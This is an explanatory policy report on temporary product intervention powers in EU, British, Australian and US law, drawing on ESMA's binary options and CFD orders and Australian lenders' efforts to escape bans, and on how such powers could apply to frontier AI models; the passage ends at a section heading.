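# Temporary product intervention powers for frontier AI models

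## What a temporary product intervention power is

A temporary product intervention power is a legal power that lets a regulator ban or restrict a product, or a way of selling it, for a fixed and usually renewable term. The best-known examples come from finance. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), the European Union's markets regulator, has had the power since January 2018, according to its *Product Intervention* page. Within months it was using the power to stop firms from selling binary options, a kind of all-or-nothing bet on prices, to small investors. Britain and Australia have given their financial regulators similar powers, and American drug law contains a closely related one.

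Frontier models are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability available. A regulator worried about one of them would have incomplete evidence of danger from a product already on sale, and a new law could take years. Financial regulators know this difficulty well. A temporary order might impose a capability restriction, which bars the model from a named kind of task (such as finding flaws in other people's software) but leaves the rest of it available. Or it might close one deployment channel, a route by which the model reaches users.

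### The six parts of the power

The regulator uses the power by issuing a legal order that bans or restricts something. The order's possible effects depend on six parts of the law that authorizes it: trigger, scope, procedure, term, renewal and review.

The trigger is what the regulator must find, and on what evidence, before it may issue an order. The Australian Securities and Investments Commission (ASIC) must be satisfied that a product has caused significant detriment, or harm, to consumers or is likely to do so (ASIC, *Product intervention power*, 2020). It can act even if nobody has broken the law. The detriment can be significant because a few people lose a lot or because many people lose a little. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) must establish more than ASIC. Under Article 40 of the EU's Markets in Financial Instruments Regulation (EUR-Lex, 2025), it must identify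 a significant investor protection concern or a threat to markets or financial stability. It must also find that existing EU rules do not address the threat and that national regulators have not dealt with it adequately. It may then act even before anyone has sold the product.

A legislature can also lower the standard of evidence so that a regulator can act faster. Under the U.S. Code's *Authority and criteria for classification of substances*, the Attorney General must consider eight factors before permanently adding a drug to the list of controlled substances, including its pharmacology and the state of scientific knowledge about it. To add a drug temporarily, the Attorney General must find an "imminent hazard to the public safety" but need consider only three of the eight factors: the history and pattern of abuse, its extent and significance, and the risk to public health.

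An order's scope is the set of products, firms and activities it covers. ASIC can bind one firm or a whole market, and it can ban a product or restrict a single feature. For example, it can cap leverage, the borrowed money that magnifies an investor's gains and losses. The product then stays on sale without its most dangerous feature, much as a model would under a capability restriction. An order can also cover products that do not exist yet. In a 2020 case quoted in ASIC's guide, an Australian judge held that a "class" of products need not have even one present member. This would matter a good deal for AI models, since a developer may release a successor while an order is in force. However, Australian orders cover only dealings with consumers, which would fit AI badly because many of a frontier developer's customers are businesses.

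Procedure is the set of steps between the finding and the order. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) may make temporary rules without public consultation where it considers this necessary or expedient to protect consumers, competition or market integrity. Under the FCA's *Statement of policy with respect to the making of temporary product intervention rules* (2018), its board must still consider whether the evidence is sufficient and the measure proportionate, and the FCA publishes its reasons. When ASIC (2020) announced its own guide, its deputy chair stressed that it must consult before every use of the power. However, under the Australian statute, a failure to consult does not invalidate the order.

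An order's term is how long it lasts unless someone extends it. In Britain the maximum is twelve months because, according to the consultation paper that preceded the policy, that is enough time to study the problem and, if necessary, consult on a permanent solution.

Renewal is a fresh decision to continue an order past its term. ASIC must first send the responsible minister a report and obtain the minister's approval. It can then extend the order for a set period, more than once if needed, or make it permanent.

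Review means that the regulator or someone outside it checks an order after it is issued. In Australia, a firm subject to an individual order can ask a tribunal to reconsider the merits, and parliament can disallow a market-wide order. The FCA may also examine its own rules midway through their term for side effects, evasion by firms, and new evidence that a rule is unnecessary. Under US drug law, however, a temporary order "is not subject to judicial review".

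| Power | Before the order | First term | Afterwards | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESMA, financial products | Notice to national regulators | Review at least every six months | Renewal, for a year at a time after two renewals | EUR-Lex |
| FCA, financial products | No public consultation needed | Up to 12 months | No renewal, and no similar temporary rule for 12 months | FCA |
| ASIC, financial and credit products | Consultation | Up to 18 months | Extension or permanence with the minister's approval | ASIC |
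| US Attorney General, drugs | 30 days' public notice | Two years | Up to one more year, while proceedings for permanent control continue | U.S. Code |

The European limit rose from three months to six in January 2022, as a briefing on the legal news site Mondaq explains, although ESMA's own page still gives three months. The amended Article 40 refers to reviews and renewals but does not state that a ban lapses if ESMA does nothing. By contrast, Article 45 of the same regulation, on ESMA's limits to trading positions, provides that a measure ESMA has not renewed "shall automatically expire". If orders under a power over AI models are meant to end by default, the law creating that power should state this explicitly.

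### How it differs from licences, recalls and other powers

Under an intervention power, a product can lawfully be sold until the regulator acts, and the regulator has to justify acting. Under a licensing scheme, the seller must get permission first. ASIC does not intend to use its power to approve products in advance, because it thinks buyers would come to take the absence of an order as a sign of low risk. ESMA can act before a product is launched, but its power is still not a licensing scheme, because sellers of all other products don't need its permission.

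A recall retrieves goods that buyers already have, whereas Australian product intervention orders don't apply to products that customers acquired before the order came into force. However, the treatment of renewals matters for services. ASIC counts each renewal of an insurance policy as a new issue of the product, so an order can affect existing customers when they next renew.

Court injunctions usually begin with somebody who alleges a legal wrong, and they bind particular parties. A regulator can issue a temporary order where no one has done wrong, and it can bind firms that no one has accused. A fine depends on wrongdoing too. ESMA, for instance, may fine the data-reporting firms it supervises only for an intentional or negligent breach, up to €200,000, and a fine by itself takes nothing off the market. (A firm that defies an intervention order has of course broken the law, and ASIC can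 then seek civil or criminal penalties.)

People are perhaps most likely to confuse the power with a general pause on AI development. A pause would stop companies from building more capable models, whereas an intervention order stops the supply of one product or part of it. The developer can still train, test and repair the model while the order is in force, and the order's term is largely meant to allow time for repairs.

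### How a frontier model reaches its users

A model consists of weights, the billions of numbers that training produces. Whoever holds the weights and has enough computing power can run the model, so the practical effect of an order depends on where the weights are.

In hosted chat, a person types into an app or website and the developer's servers run the model. A programming interface, or API, lets other companies' software send requests to those servers, so one model may power many products that do not carry its name. Agent products give the model tools and let it carry out long jobs, such as writing and running code, with little supervision. In cloud resale, a cloud company sells its own customers access to the model. Amazon offered Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 this way through its Bedrock service, according to AI Radar, an automated digest of Amazon's cloud announcements. A developer can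 also publish the model's weights for anyone to download and run.

The developer can switch off hosted chat and its own API at any time. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) points out that the weights of a model served through an API never leave the developer's servers. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) announced the shutdown of two models for every customer on the day the government's order arrived. Agents that rely on the same servers also lose the model, although an outside company that built such an agent may be able to connect it to a competitor's model. That would be substitution, the move to a similar product that the order does not cover. When a cloud company resells the model, that company may control the shutoff, so a careful order would name both firms.

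A developer that has released open weights can take down its own download page but cannot disable the copies that other people hold. The distinction between an intervention order and a recall is therefore clear for most goods but not for AI. A user of a hosted model has no copy, and every request is a new act of supply, so even an order that only bars future supply ends all use at once. With open weights, the same order stops further distribution by the firms it binds, but people can still run the copies they already have.

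### The case for a time limit, and the case against

The argument for a time limit is that a regulator can act on incomplete evidence, because a mistaken order will end by itself. A little arithmetic makes the argument more exact. Suppose that a regulator bans something for T months, and that there is a probability p that the ban is a mistake. A mistaken ban costs c a month in lost use. A justified ban prevents harm worth h a month, from a danger that will last D months, longer than T. If the order simply lapses, the expected loss is:

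p × c × T + (1 − p) × h × (D − T)

The left-hand part is the loss from banning something harmless, and the right-hand part is the harm that returns when a justified ban expires. Both change linearly with T, so the total is smallest with either no ban or a ban for the full D months. On these assumptions, a ban of intermediate length is worthwhile only if the regulator learns something before T that could change its decision about renewal.

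*Temporary Legislation* (Gersen 2007) makes a similar case for statutes that expire. A legislature that must decide again later will have information at least as good as it had at first, so it is more likely to choose the right policy, and the gain is greatest where uncertainty is high. Gersen adds that people tend to overestimate new and vivid dangers, and that some of this bias may fade before the renewal date. *Regulating in the Dark* (2014) describes a similar problem in finance, where firms move faster than their regulators and even well-informed rules are prone to error.

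But this works only if the learning happens and somebody uses it. Gersen concedes that legislators may scrutinize temporary measures less because they are temporary. The Congressional Research Service's *HALT Fentanyl Act Permanently Controls Fentanyl-Related Substances* (2025) recounts a cautionary case. In February 2018 the US Drug Enforcement Administration placed a whole class of chemical relatives of the opioid fentanyl under the strictest controls for two years. Congress extended the order in 2020, then several more times, and in July 2025 made the controls permanent. The class contains thousands of chemicals, and the effects of many remain unknown, which seems to have kept the agency from imposing permanent controls through its ordinary procedure. The missing evidence therefore prolonged the order instead of ending it. The controls may have been right, but the expiry date did little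 to establish whether they were.

A time limit can also end an order too early, before the problem has gone. In Britain, for example, if the FCA has no permanent rule ready after twelve months, the ban ends and the FCA must wait another twelve months before it can issue a similar temporary one. Short terms also create more work for regulators. ESMA found its three-monthly reviews so burdensome that it suggested temporary measures of eighteen months.

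Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, goes further and argues that sunset clauses, which end a law on a set date unless the legislature renews it, lack the benefits their supporters claim and damage the legislative process. Kysar is writing about Congress, and particularly the claim that expiry dates make it budget more honestly, so the criticism applies only partly to a regulator's orders. Jones and Quandt's comparison of American states, in *The Economic Effects of Sunset Laws*, is more useful for design. They found that sunset laws work best where people find the expiry date credible and renewal is an active choice. A fixed term therefore loses most of its purpose if orders can be renewed by habit.

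### Speed, legal durability and capture

Speed is the time between credible evidence of danger and an order taking effect. A power passes this test if the order takes effect before the danger can spread. For a hosted model, this probably means within days. National financial regulators in the EU can act that quickly, because in exceptional cases they may impose measures for up to three months after giving their counterparts 24 hours' notice. A thirty-day notice period like the one in American drug law would leave a dangerous model on sale for a month. The standard is stricter for open weights, because an order that takes effect after publication is already late.

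Legal durability is whether an order survives challenge in court and stays in force as long as the public needs it. The regulator must be able to show a judge that it had the legal authority to act and evidence that met the trigger, and it must be able to renew the order without a gap while the danger lasts. An order fails this test if a court suspends it after two weeks, however quickly the regulator issued it, or if it is legally sound but expires while the danger remains.

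A public power is captured when it serves a regulated firm, a rival firm or a politician instead of the public. A power passes the test for capture if the regulator treats models with similar capabilities and safeguards alike, whoever made them, and if outsiders can confirm this from published reasons. In a passage that Rozenshtein quotes, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, asks for a government power to block dangerous models, but with "protective measures against political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". Anthropic would be subject to the power, so it has an interest in such protections, as does the public. Capture can also mean that the regulator never issues an order, or that a developer persuades it to drop one. According to Gersen, opponents of a short-lived law have little reason to spend effort on early repeal when blocking its renewal is easier, which makes the renewal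 date the most likely time for pressure.

A design choice that helps a power pass one test may make it harder to pass another. Congress barred judicial review of temporary drug orders, which made them hard to overturn but also removed one way someone might have exposed misuse. Consultation slows a regulator down, but it can record the evidence a court will later want to see.

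## The European ban on binary options and limits on leveraged bets

ESMA's orders on binary options and contracts for difference ran from July 2018 to July 2019, and ESMA published its reasons at almost every step. The orders are probably the closest thing to a working model for a temporary power over AI.

A binary option pays its buyer a fixed sum if a stated event happens, such as the euro trading above a certain price in ten minutes, and usually nothing otherwise. The firm selling the option normally takes the other side of the bet, so it gains when its customer loses.

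A contract for difference (CFD) pays the customer the change in the price of something, such as a share or a currency, without the customer owning it. The customer deposits only a fraction of the contract's value, called the margin, so a small price change can produce a large gain or loss.

ESMA banned the sale of binary options to retail (non-professional) clients. It let firms keep selling CFDs to these clients, but only within limits.

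### What ESMA had to establish

Before acting, Article 40 required ESMA to find an investor protection concern, a gap in EU rules and inadequate national action. Its measures had to be proportionate, meaning that any harm to investors or market efficiency could not outweigh the benefits. They also could not create a risk of regulatory arbitrage, in which firms avoid a rule by moving their business somewhere it does not apply.

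ESMA explained how it met these conditions in *Additional information on the agreed product intervention measures* (2018). It was concerned that most retail customers were losing money on products they could not easily understand or price. Existing sales rules left a gap because a firm had to assess whether a CFD was appropriate for a customer, but could sell it after a simple warning even if it had concluded that the CFD was inappropriate. Some national regulators had already stepped in. Germany's had restricted CFDs in May 2017, according to BaFin's *General Administrative Act pursuant to Article 42 of Regulation (EU) No 600/2014* (2019). But firms sold these products online across borders, and ESMA concluded that only a common minimum standard for the whole EU would be enough.

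ESMA considered different measures proportionate for the two products. It thought that limits could make CFDs tolerable, but that binary options met no genuine investment need and only a ban would be enough.

Article 42 gives national regulators their own power to intervene, under similar conditions. Unlike ESMA's EU-wide bans, theirs can be permanent, but they apply only to business in or from the regulator's own country. A national regulator must consult its counterparts in countries that its measure would significantly affect, and must normally notify ESMA and all its counterparts a month in advance. ESMA then publishes an opinion on whether the measure is justified and proportionate. The regulator can go against that opinion, but must publicly explain why.

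Neither power covered fund management companies, some of which sell investments directly to the public. In its advice to the European Commission on how the powers had worked, ESMA (2020) warned that these companies could keep selling a fund that other sellers were banned from selling, and asked for the law to cover them too.

### From warning to ban in 199 days

ESMA had worried about these products for years. It set up a task force on CFDs in July 2015 and warned investors again in July 2016. Its June 2017 *Statement on preparatory work of the European Securities and Markets Authority* discussed using a power that ESMA would not have until January 2018.

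On 15 December 2017 ESMA announced that it was considering a ban on binary options and restrictions on contracts for difference (CFDs), according to the French regulator's *ESMA announces its intention to activate Article 40 of MiFID 2* (AMF, 2018). Its power to impose such measures took effect on 3 January 2018. ESMA opened a call for evidence on 18 January (the date in a later AMF measure) and closed it on 5 February (Mondaq, *European Securities and Markets Authority confirms product intervention*). It agreed on the measures on 27 March, formally adopted them on 22 May and published them on 1 June. The ban on binary options applied from 2 July and the CFD limits from 1 August.

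The binary options ban came into force 199 days after the December announcement, and the CFD limits came into force 229 days after it. ESMA had the power to impose these measures for all but the first 19 of those days. Consultation was a small part of the delay, since the call for evidence was open for only 18 days. A much larger part came after ESMA had agreed what to do, including 97 days for binary options.

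Preparing the decisions in the EU's official languages took some of those 97 days. ESMA also announced its agreement early so that firms could change their business models and computer systems before the rules applied. An order to withdraw a hosted AI model would need far less notice, but a capability restriction might need more, since the developer may have to build and test a filter first. A procedure that took 199 days for products that regulators had been watching since 2015 would still be much too slow for a dangerous model.

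### The evidence of losses

ESMA's main evidence on CFDs came from national regulators, including those of Spain, France, Ireland, Poland and Britain. Their studies showed that 74–89% of retail accounts typically lost money, and that average losses per customer ranged from €1,600 to €29,000. The ranges are wide because the studies covered different national markets.

The figures do not show how much of the loss was due to leverage. One firm told ESMA that a broad range of leveraged products would probably show similar percentages. Others blamed certain badly behaved firms and argued that ESMA should have tightened the rules on those firms and left the product alone. ESMA replied that firms across the European market commonly offered very high leverage and no protection against owing more than one had deposited. This reply seems right, though incomplete. If nearly every seller offers the same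 dangerous feature, pursuing sellers one at a time is slow and leaves most customers exposed.

ESMA also pointed to how firms sold CFDs. Some offered new customers holidays, cars or bonuses, often on condition that they deposited money and made a certain number of trades. Some did not hedge their customers' bets, so they profited directly when customers lost.

The case against binary options relied more on arithmetic. Suppose a firm pays €180 on a €100 stake if a currency rises in the next ten minutes, and the chance of a rise is one in two. The customer's expected result is 0.5 × €180 − €100, a loss of €10 per bet, or €500 over fifty bets. ESMA objected that binary options have negative expected returns by design, so the more often customers bet, the more likely they are to end up behind. A regulator can establish this from the contract terms before anyone has lost money.

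An AI regulator will seldom have either kind of evidence. A new model has no record of losses by thousands of customers, and nobody can judge its dangers from its terms of sale. The regulator would have to rely mostly on tests of what the model can do.

### The limits on CFDs

ESMA capped leverage according to how much the price of the underlying asset tends to move. Before the order, some firms offered retail customers leverage of 500:1, at which a 0.2% price move against the customer wipes out the margin. ESMA chose its caps with reference to a 5% probability that a firm would have to close a customer's position.

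| What the CFD tracks | Maximum leverage | Minimum margin | Adverse price move that forces closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major currency pairs | 30:1 | 3.33% | about 1.7% |
| Other currency pairs, gold, major share indices | 20:1 | 5% | 2.5% |
| Other commodities and share indices | 10:1 | 10% | 5% |
| Individual shares and anything not listed here | 5:1 | 20% | 10% |
| Cryptocurrencies | 2:1 | 50% | 25% |

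The last column is for a customer with a single contract and only the minimum margin in the account. It follows from another part of the order, the margin close-out rule, which requires a firm to start closing a customer's positions once the account falls below half of the required margin. Firms had previously chosen this threshold themselves, and some let accounts fall to nothing.

The order also included negative balance protection, so a customer could not lose more than the money in the CFD account. It banned bonuses and gifts for trading, and required each firm to state in its advertising what percentage of its retail accounts had lost money over the past year.

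ESMA first proposed applying the close-out rule to each position separately, but after reading the consultation responses it decided that applying the rule to the account as a whole was more proportionate. It kept its leverage caps, though many individual traders objected that they were too low and some consumer representatives wanted a complete ban on selling CFDs to retail clients.

### Three renewals and an expiry

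Each order lasted three months. ESMA renewed both of them three times.

| | Binary options | CFDs |
|---|---|---|
| First term began | 2 July 2018 | 1 August 2018 |
| First renewal | 2 October 2018, with some products exempted | 1 November 2018, with a shorter risk warning allowed |
| Second renewal | 2 January 2019, same terms | 1 February 2019, same terms |
| Third renewal | 2 April 2019, same terms | 1 May 2019, same terms |
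| Last day in force | 1 July 2019 | 31 July 2019 |

At the first renewal, ESMA (2018) exempted binary options on which the customer could not lose money overall. It also exempted those that ran for at least 90 days, came with an approved prospectus and left the seller with no stake in the outcome. ESMA made a smaller change to the CFD order, allowing a shorter warning with a link to the full text on advertising platforms whose message limits were too short for the required one.

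These corrections were sensible, and without a review the mistakes might have stayed in force longer. But the reviews hardly tested whether the orders were still justified. In *Decision (EU) 2018/2064* (2018), ESMA renewed the ban on binary options for the second time on the grounds that it "did not obtain evidence contradicting its overall finding" of a significant concern. It used much the same reasoning each time it renewed the CFD limits. Under this reasoning, a ban is renewed unless evidence against it appears, and a ban tends to prevent such evidence from appearing. Once firms had stopped selling binary options to retail customers, there were no new customers whose results could have changed ESMA's mind.

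The developer and the regulator, by contrast, can keep testing a frontier model while the public has no access to it. A renewal rule for AI could therefore require new test results each time, which is more than ESMA required of itself.

The orders ended because national rules gradually took their place. When ESMA renewed the CFD limits in January 2019, no regulator in an EU country had yet used its own power under Article 42. Norway, which is outside the EU but follows its financial rules, had copied ESMA's measures, and Romania had passed a similar law. National regulators perhaps saw little reason to hurry while a European order was in force. ESMA published its first opinions on national measures on 26 March 2019 and had issued 51 by February 2020.

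ESMA let the CFD limits lapse on 31 July because most national regulators now had permanent rules at least as strict, as ESMA (2019) explained. Some regulators went further, such as Britain's FCA, which also restricted products that resembled CFDs, as the law firm A&O Shearman noted. But some countries did not yet have such rules. ESMA issued its opinion on the CFD rules of Cyprus, where many CFD firms are based, on 27 September, eight weeks after the European limits ended. Customers elsewhere had some protection in the meantime, since a Cypriot firm selling to Germans, for example, had to follow the German rules.

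### What happened to customers

The ban on binary options did what ESMA wanted. By 2020, the EU generally had no authorized retail market for them, and national regulators had found few breaches.

For CFDs, ESMA compared the months after the limits took effect with the same months a year earlier. The number of retail accounts fell, as did the volume of trading and the amount of money in the accounts. In *Decision (EU) 2019/155* (2019), which covered August to October 2018, ESMA also reported much lower average costs for customers and fewer forced closures. Fewer accounts fell below zero, and those that did fell by smaller amounts. (A sudden price jump could still push an account below zero, but the firm then had to reset it to zero at its own expense.)

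The share of accounts making a profit stayed roughly the same under the limits, which suggests that customers were better off mainly because they traded less and paid less in charges.

ESMA interpreted these comparisons cautiously. In *Decision (EU) 2018/1636* (2018), it reported that the share of profitable accounts had fallen slightly between August 2017 and August 2018, but attributed this mainly to cryptocurrency prices. It noted that Bitcoin rose by 65.8% during August 2017 and fell by 9.3% during August 2018. The customers had also changed, because some active traders had become professional clients or perhaps moved to firms outside the EU. ESMA considered average costs a better measure than profits because they depend less on market conditions.

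ESMA's renewal decisions and its 2020 advice also describe only the direction of these changes, not their size. The stakeholder group that advises ESMA asked for more information on the effects of the leverage limits in different countries and on the number of customers who had become professional clients. Without such figures, it is hard to say how much good the limits did.

### Professional clients and firms abroad

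The orders did not cover professional clients, and a retail customer can ask to become one. Broadly, EU law requires the customer to meet two of three tests: frequent trading, a portfolio of more than €500,000, and relevant work experience in finance. Once the customer becomes a professional client, the leverage caps no longer apply. National regulators reported more of these requests for both binary options and CFDs, although the numbers for binary options were small compared with the previous retail market. ESMA found that some CFD firms were advertising professional status to their customers.

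ESMA had little reason to think that experienced traders needed less protection. When firms proposed a category for more sophisticated retail clients, ESMA replied that customers' results did not appear to vary systematically with their number of previous trades. Yet frequent trading is one of the tests for professional status, which exempted clients from the restrictions. An AI order might similarly exempt vetted users, such as security researchers, while blocking everyone else. That exemption would be safe only if the vetting tested for something that reduced the danger.

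Other customers moved to firms outside the EU. Some of these firms approached European customers directly, and some EU firms invited customers to move their accounts to a sister company elsewhere. EU law lets an unauthorized foreign firm serve European customers only when the customer takes the initiative, which is difficult to police online. In July 2019, shortly before the CFD limits expired, ESMA (2019) was still reminding firms of the rules on professional status. In the accompanying press release, ESMA warned them not to use foreign companies to get around the limits.

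It is unclear how many customers left. When ESMA asked for evidence in September 2019, it received only ten responses, eight of them from firms or industry associations. Several reported more trading with unregulated or non-EU firms. Those respondents had an interest in showing that the limits had backfired, but ESMA had also seen this behavior itself. A third form of substitution was a move to other leveraged products that the order didn't cover. Australia's regulator later had to deal with similar products when it issued its own orders.

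### Why three months was too short

ESMA was supposed to learn from experience during each term, but the first renewals left it almost no time to do so. On 22 August 2018, only 51 days after the ban on binary options took effect, its board agreed to renew it. The remaining 41 days of the term were spent on formal adoption, translation and publication. For CFDs, the first review relied on data from a single month.

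Part of the burden ESMA described in its 2020 advice came from collecting and analyzing data from across the EU every few months. One industry association complained that its members could not plan or budget, and had to rebuild their business for rules that might last only three months. Some other respondents welcomed the short term, and some from the industry thought that repeated renewals meant the power was not really temporary.

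ESMA's first choice was a way to make temporary European measures permanent, for example through a legal act of the European Commission. This would also have spared national regulators from copying ESMA's rules into their own, with small differences that made cross-border business harder. Its second choice was the 18-month term. ESMA also asked for a shorter procedure for national regulators that copied its measures exactly, so that it would no longer have to write an opinion on each national measure.

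By then the EU had already agreed to six-month reviews, which began in January 2022. A measure lasting one year now needs one renewal instead of three. ESMA thought six months was still too short, because a product that raises a significant concern is unlikely to become harmless in that time.

That argument holds for a financial contract whose terms stay the same. It is weaker for AI, because a developer can add safeguards to a model in weeks and a competitor may release an equally capable model in the same period. Regulators who reviewed an AI order frequently would therefore have more changes to assess, but they would need a faster procedure than ESMA's, or paperwork would again take up most of each term.

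### Britain's single twelve-month term

The FCA's temporary rules, which need no consultation, have a simpler timetable: one term of up to twelve months and no renewal.

The FCA first used this power on contingent convertible bonds, which are bank bonds that can lose their value or turn into shares if the bank gets into difficulty. In August 2014 it announced that firms would no longer be allowed to sell them to ordinary retail investors, although wealthy and sophisticated investors could still buy them. The rules took effect on 1 October 2014, 57 days after the announcement. On 1 October 2015, after a consultation, permanent restrictions replaced them.

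The second case concerned speculative mini-bonds, which companies sold to the public to raise money for lending, investment or property. On 26 November 2019 the FCA announced a ban on marketing them to most retail investors, which took effect 36 days later, on 1 January 2020. The FCA consulted during 2020 and made the ban permanent from 1 January 2021. It also extended the ban to some similar bonds that were listed on an exchange but rarely traded.

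The FCA needed one decision to cover twelve months, while ESMA needed four. In both cases, the permanent rules began as the temporary ones ended. The FCA's longer term explains only part of the difference. The FCA can also write permanent rules itself, whereas ESMA had to wait for about thirty national regulators to do so. An AI regulator with no way to make permanent rules would be in ESMA's position, however long its temporary rules lasted.

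All four products ended up under permanent restrictions. The British and European cases are therefore good evidence that a temporary order can limit harm while regulators write lasting rules, but no regulator in these cases dropped an order because the danger had passed. With AI, regulators may more often need to lift an order than to replace it with lasting rules, for instance once a developer has fixed a model's safeguards.

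The freedom to skip consultation did not guarantee speed either. London Capital & Finance, the best-known seller of mini-bonds, collapsed in January 2019, owing more than 11,000 investors about £237 million. The FCA took ten months after the collapse to announce its ban, though it then needed only 36 days to bring it into force.

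## How sellers redesign products to escape a ban

An order that describes the banned product narrowly is easy to justify, because the regulator has evidence about exactly that product, but a seller can often escape it with a small change. A broad description is harder to escape but harder to justify, because it covers products that nobody has shown to be harmful. Australian lenders and the makers of synthetic opioids changed their products to avoid bans. Under ESMA's measures, some customers avoided the limits by becoming professional clients, with no change to the product.

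### A capped loan with an uncapped partner

Australia's National Credit Code exempts some very short loans from consumer credit law. To qualify, a loan can last no more than 62 days, with fees of no more than 5% of the amount lent and interest of no more than 24% a year. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *Australian Securities and Investments Commission v BSF Solutions Pty Ltd (Penalty)* (2026), two companies began using this exemption in 2010. One lent the money and kept its fee within the limit. The other signed a separate contract with the borrower to arrange and manage the loan, and charged far more.

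ASIC sued in 2014 and lost. The judge decided that the partner's charges paid for services and had no direct relationship with the loan. By 2016 the lender Gold-Silver Standard Finance and the service company Cigno were using much the same model. ASIC's *Product Intervention Order Notice* (2022) estimates that at least 270,000 people borrowed under this model between May 2016 and April 2019, and that the service company collected about 98% of the fees.

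One of ASIC's case studies, quoted in the Federal Court of Australia's *Cigno Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2021), concerned a woman on unemployment benefit who borrowed A$120. She agreed to repay it in four fortnightly installments:

| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| Loan | A$120.00 |
| Lender's fee (5% of the loan) | A$6.00 |
| Cigno's "financial supply fee" | A$90.00 |
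| Cigno's account-keeping fee, eight weeks at A$5.95 | A$47.60 |
| Total to repay | A$263.60 |

If the exemption's limits had applied to both companies together, she would have owed about A$130, including interest. She could not afford the payments and defaulted at once. Further fees raised her debt to A$1,189, or 9.9 times what she had borrowed. About 60% of the service company's revenue from these loans came from fees connected with missed payments.

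### The 2019 order and Cigno's challenge

ASIC received its intervention power in April 2019 and first used it on these loans. It opened a consultation in July, made the order on 12 September and brought it into force two days later. ASIC (2019) reported that only two of the 35 submissions opposed the proposal. The procedure took less than eleven weeks, so a duty to consult does not have to make a regulator as slow as ESMA was.

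The order still allowed short loans but required the combined fees of the lender and any associated company to stay within the 5% limit. It also bound the companies' directors personally. ASIC could act even though a court had already found the lending model lawful.

Cigno asked the Federal Court to overturn the order eight days after ASIC made it. It mainly argued that the harm had to come from the financial product itself. That product was the loan, which cost the borrower only 5%. The expensive part was the service contract, which was not a financial product.

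The court rejected this argument in April 2020, and three appeal judges also rejected it in June 2021. They held that ASIC could consider how a product reached its customers and what came with it, because a product "exists to be deployed". They also accepted that the loans formed a "class" of products, because ASIC had described the lending model in general terms and other firms might adopt it later.

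Cigno and its lender had stopped using the model when the order took effect, so the litigation did not delay the protection. But by the time ASIC won the appeal, the order had been out of force for more than three months.

### How the lenders changed the model

The 2019 order applied only to lenders that relied on the exemption for short loans. The Code has a separate exemption for continuing credit, where a customer can draw several advances and repayments restore the available credit, much as with a credit card. By October 2019 Cigno was working with a different lender, BHF Solutions, under the continuing credit exemption. Cigno still charged its own fees under a separate contract.

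ASIC proposed an order against this continuing-credit model in July 2020. In November it changed the draft to exclude buy now, pay later services, which can use the same kind of credit contract to let shoppers spread the cost of a purchase. A definition based only on the form of the contract would have covered them too.

ASIC then abandoned the proposal and let the 2019 order expire on 13 March 2021. ASIC (2022) explained that the law had left it unclear whether ASIC could use the power to control what a product costs. Parliament removed the ambiguity on 24 June 2021, but ASIC did not begin consulting on new orders until December, and they took effect on 15 July 2022. Borrowers went without an order for sixteen months, including nearly thirteen after Parliament had fixed the law.

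Two related companies, BSF Solutions and Cigno Australia, used the gap to sell loans almost identical to the banned ones. In July 2021 one customer borrowed A$175, and within three months the charges came to A$572.50. The expired order would have limited them to A$14.36.

The 2022 orders covered both the short-term and the continuing-credit lending models. ASIC (2022) defined a continuing-credit "contract" to include a combination of contracts, so lenders could not escape that order by splitting one arrangement across several documents. But each order applied only to lenders claiming the relevant exemption.

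On 20 July 2022, five days after the orders took effect, BSF Solutions and Cigno Australia signed an agreement for another lending model. According to the Federal Court of Australia's *BSF Solutions Pty Ltd v Australian Securities and Investments Commission* (2025), BSF Solutions, the lender, now charged no interest and no fee except for late payment. Cigno Australia charged an account-keeping fee that depended partly on the size and length of the loan. The companies argued that these fees paid for services and that neither company charged for credit. If so, they did not need an exemption, and the orders did not apply.

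| Model | Why the companies said credit law did not apply | What stopped new loans |
|---|---|---|
| Short-term credit | Exemption for loans of up to 62 days | The 2019 order, until it expired |
| Continuing credit | Exemption for continuing credit | A court ruling in June 2022 |
| No upfront charge | No charge for credit at all | An anti-avoidance law in December 2022 |

The courts eventually rejected the companies' argument. In June 2022, in ASIC's case against the continuing-credit model, the appeal court ruled that a fee can be a charge for credit in commercial substance even if a separate company collects it for "services". In May 2024 a judge applied the same reasoning to the no-upfront-charge model and found that the companies had been lending without a licence. The appeal court agreed in July 2025. ASIC won that case under ordinary credit law, without relying on a breach of its orders.

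By then the model had reached more than 100,000 customers and brought in A$93.5 million in fees. In April 2026 the two companies and their directors received penalties totaling A$7 million, about 7.5% of the fees but nearly twice the companies' reported net profit of A$3.7 million. The customers had not received refunds, and the companies' bank accounts together had held only about A$54,000 in May 2024. ASIC (2026) has appealed, arguing that the penalties are too small to deter others and that the court should have considered revenue instead of profit.

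The judge found that the companies had honestly relied on lawyers' advice about the changes needed to trade legally and comply with the orders. ASIC is challenging his treatment of that advice too. But a company acting in good faith can still defeat a badly drawn order. Any well-advised firm will ask what it may still sell, and the most profitable option is likely to be the product closest to the banned one.

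### Banning the attempt to avoid an order

BSF Solutions and Cigno Australia stopped making new loans on 21 December 2022, about a week after a new anti-avoidance rule in credit law took effect. The judge found that this rule was the real reason they stopped. The companies kept collecting fees from existing borrowers until the 2024 judgment.

Parliament then added a similar rule to the law on intervention orders. The *Treasury Laws Amendment (2023 Measures No. 3) Act 2023* prohibits anyone from entering into or carrying out a scheme if it would be reasonable to conclude that one of its purposes was to avoid a credit intervention order. ASIC can exempt schemes, and it can list kinds of scheme that courts will presume to have this purpose in civil cases unless the firm proves otherwise. The rule covers only orders about credit, so it would not stop a firm from redesigning a product to escape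 the ban on binary options.

The official explanation of the Australian Treasury's draft *Treasury Laws Amendment (Measures for Consultation) Bill 2023* (2023) gives two reasons for shifting the burden of proof onto the firm. The firm knows far better than ASIC why it designed a scheme, and successful avoidance schemes spread quickly. The explanation still allows a firm to move to a product that falls outside the order and does not cause similar harm, which is presumably what a regulator wants.

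This approach makes it harder for a firm to know whether it is complying. A lender can check whether its fees exceed 5% more easily than it can predict what a court will conclude about its purpose. The exemptions reduce that uncertainty, but a firm that needs one must first ask the regulator's permission, as it would under a licensing scheme.

### Eighteen months become ten years

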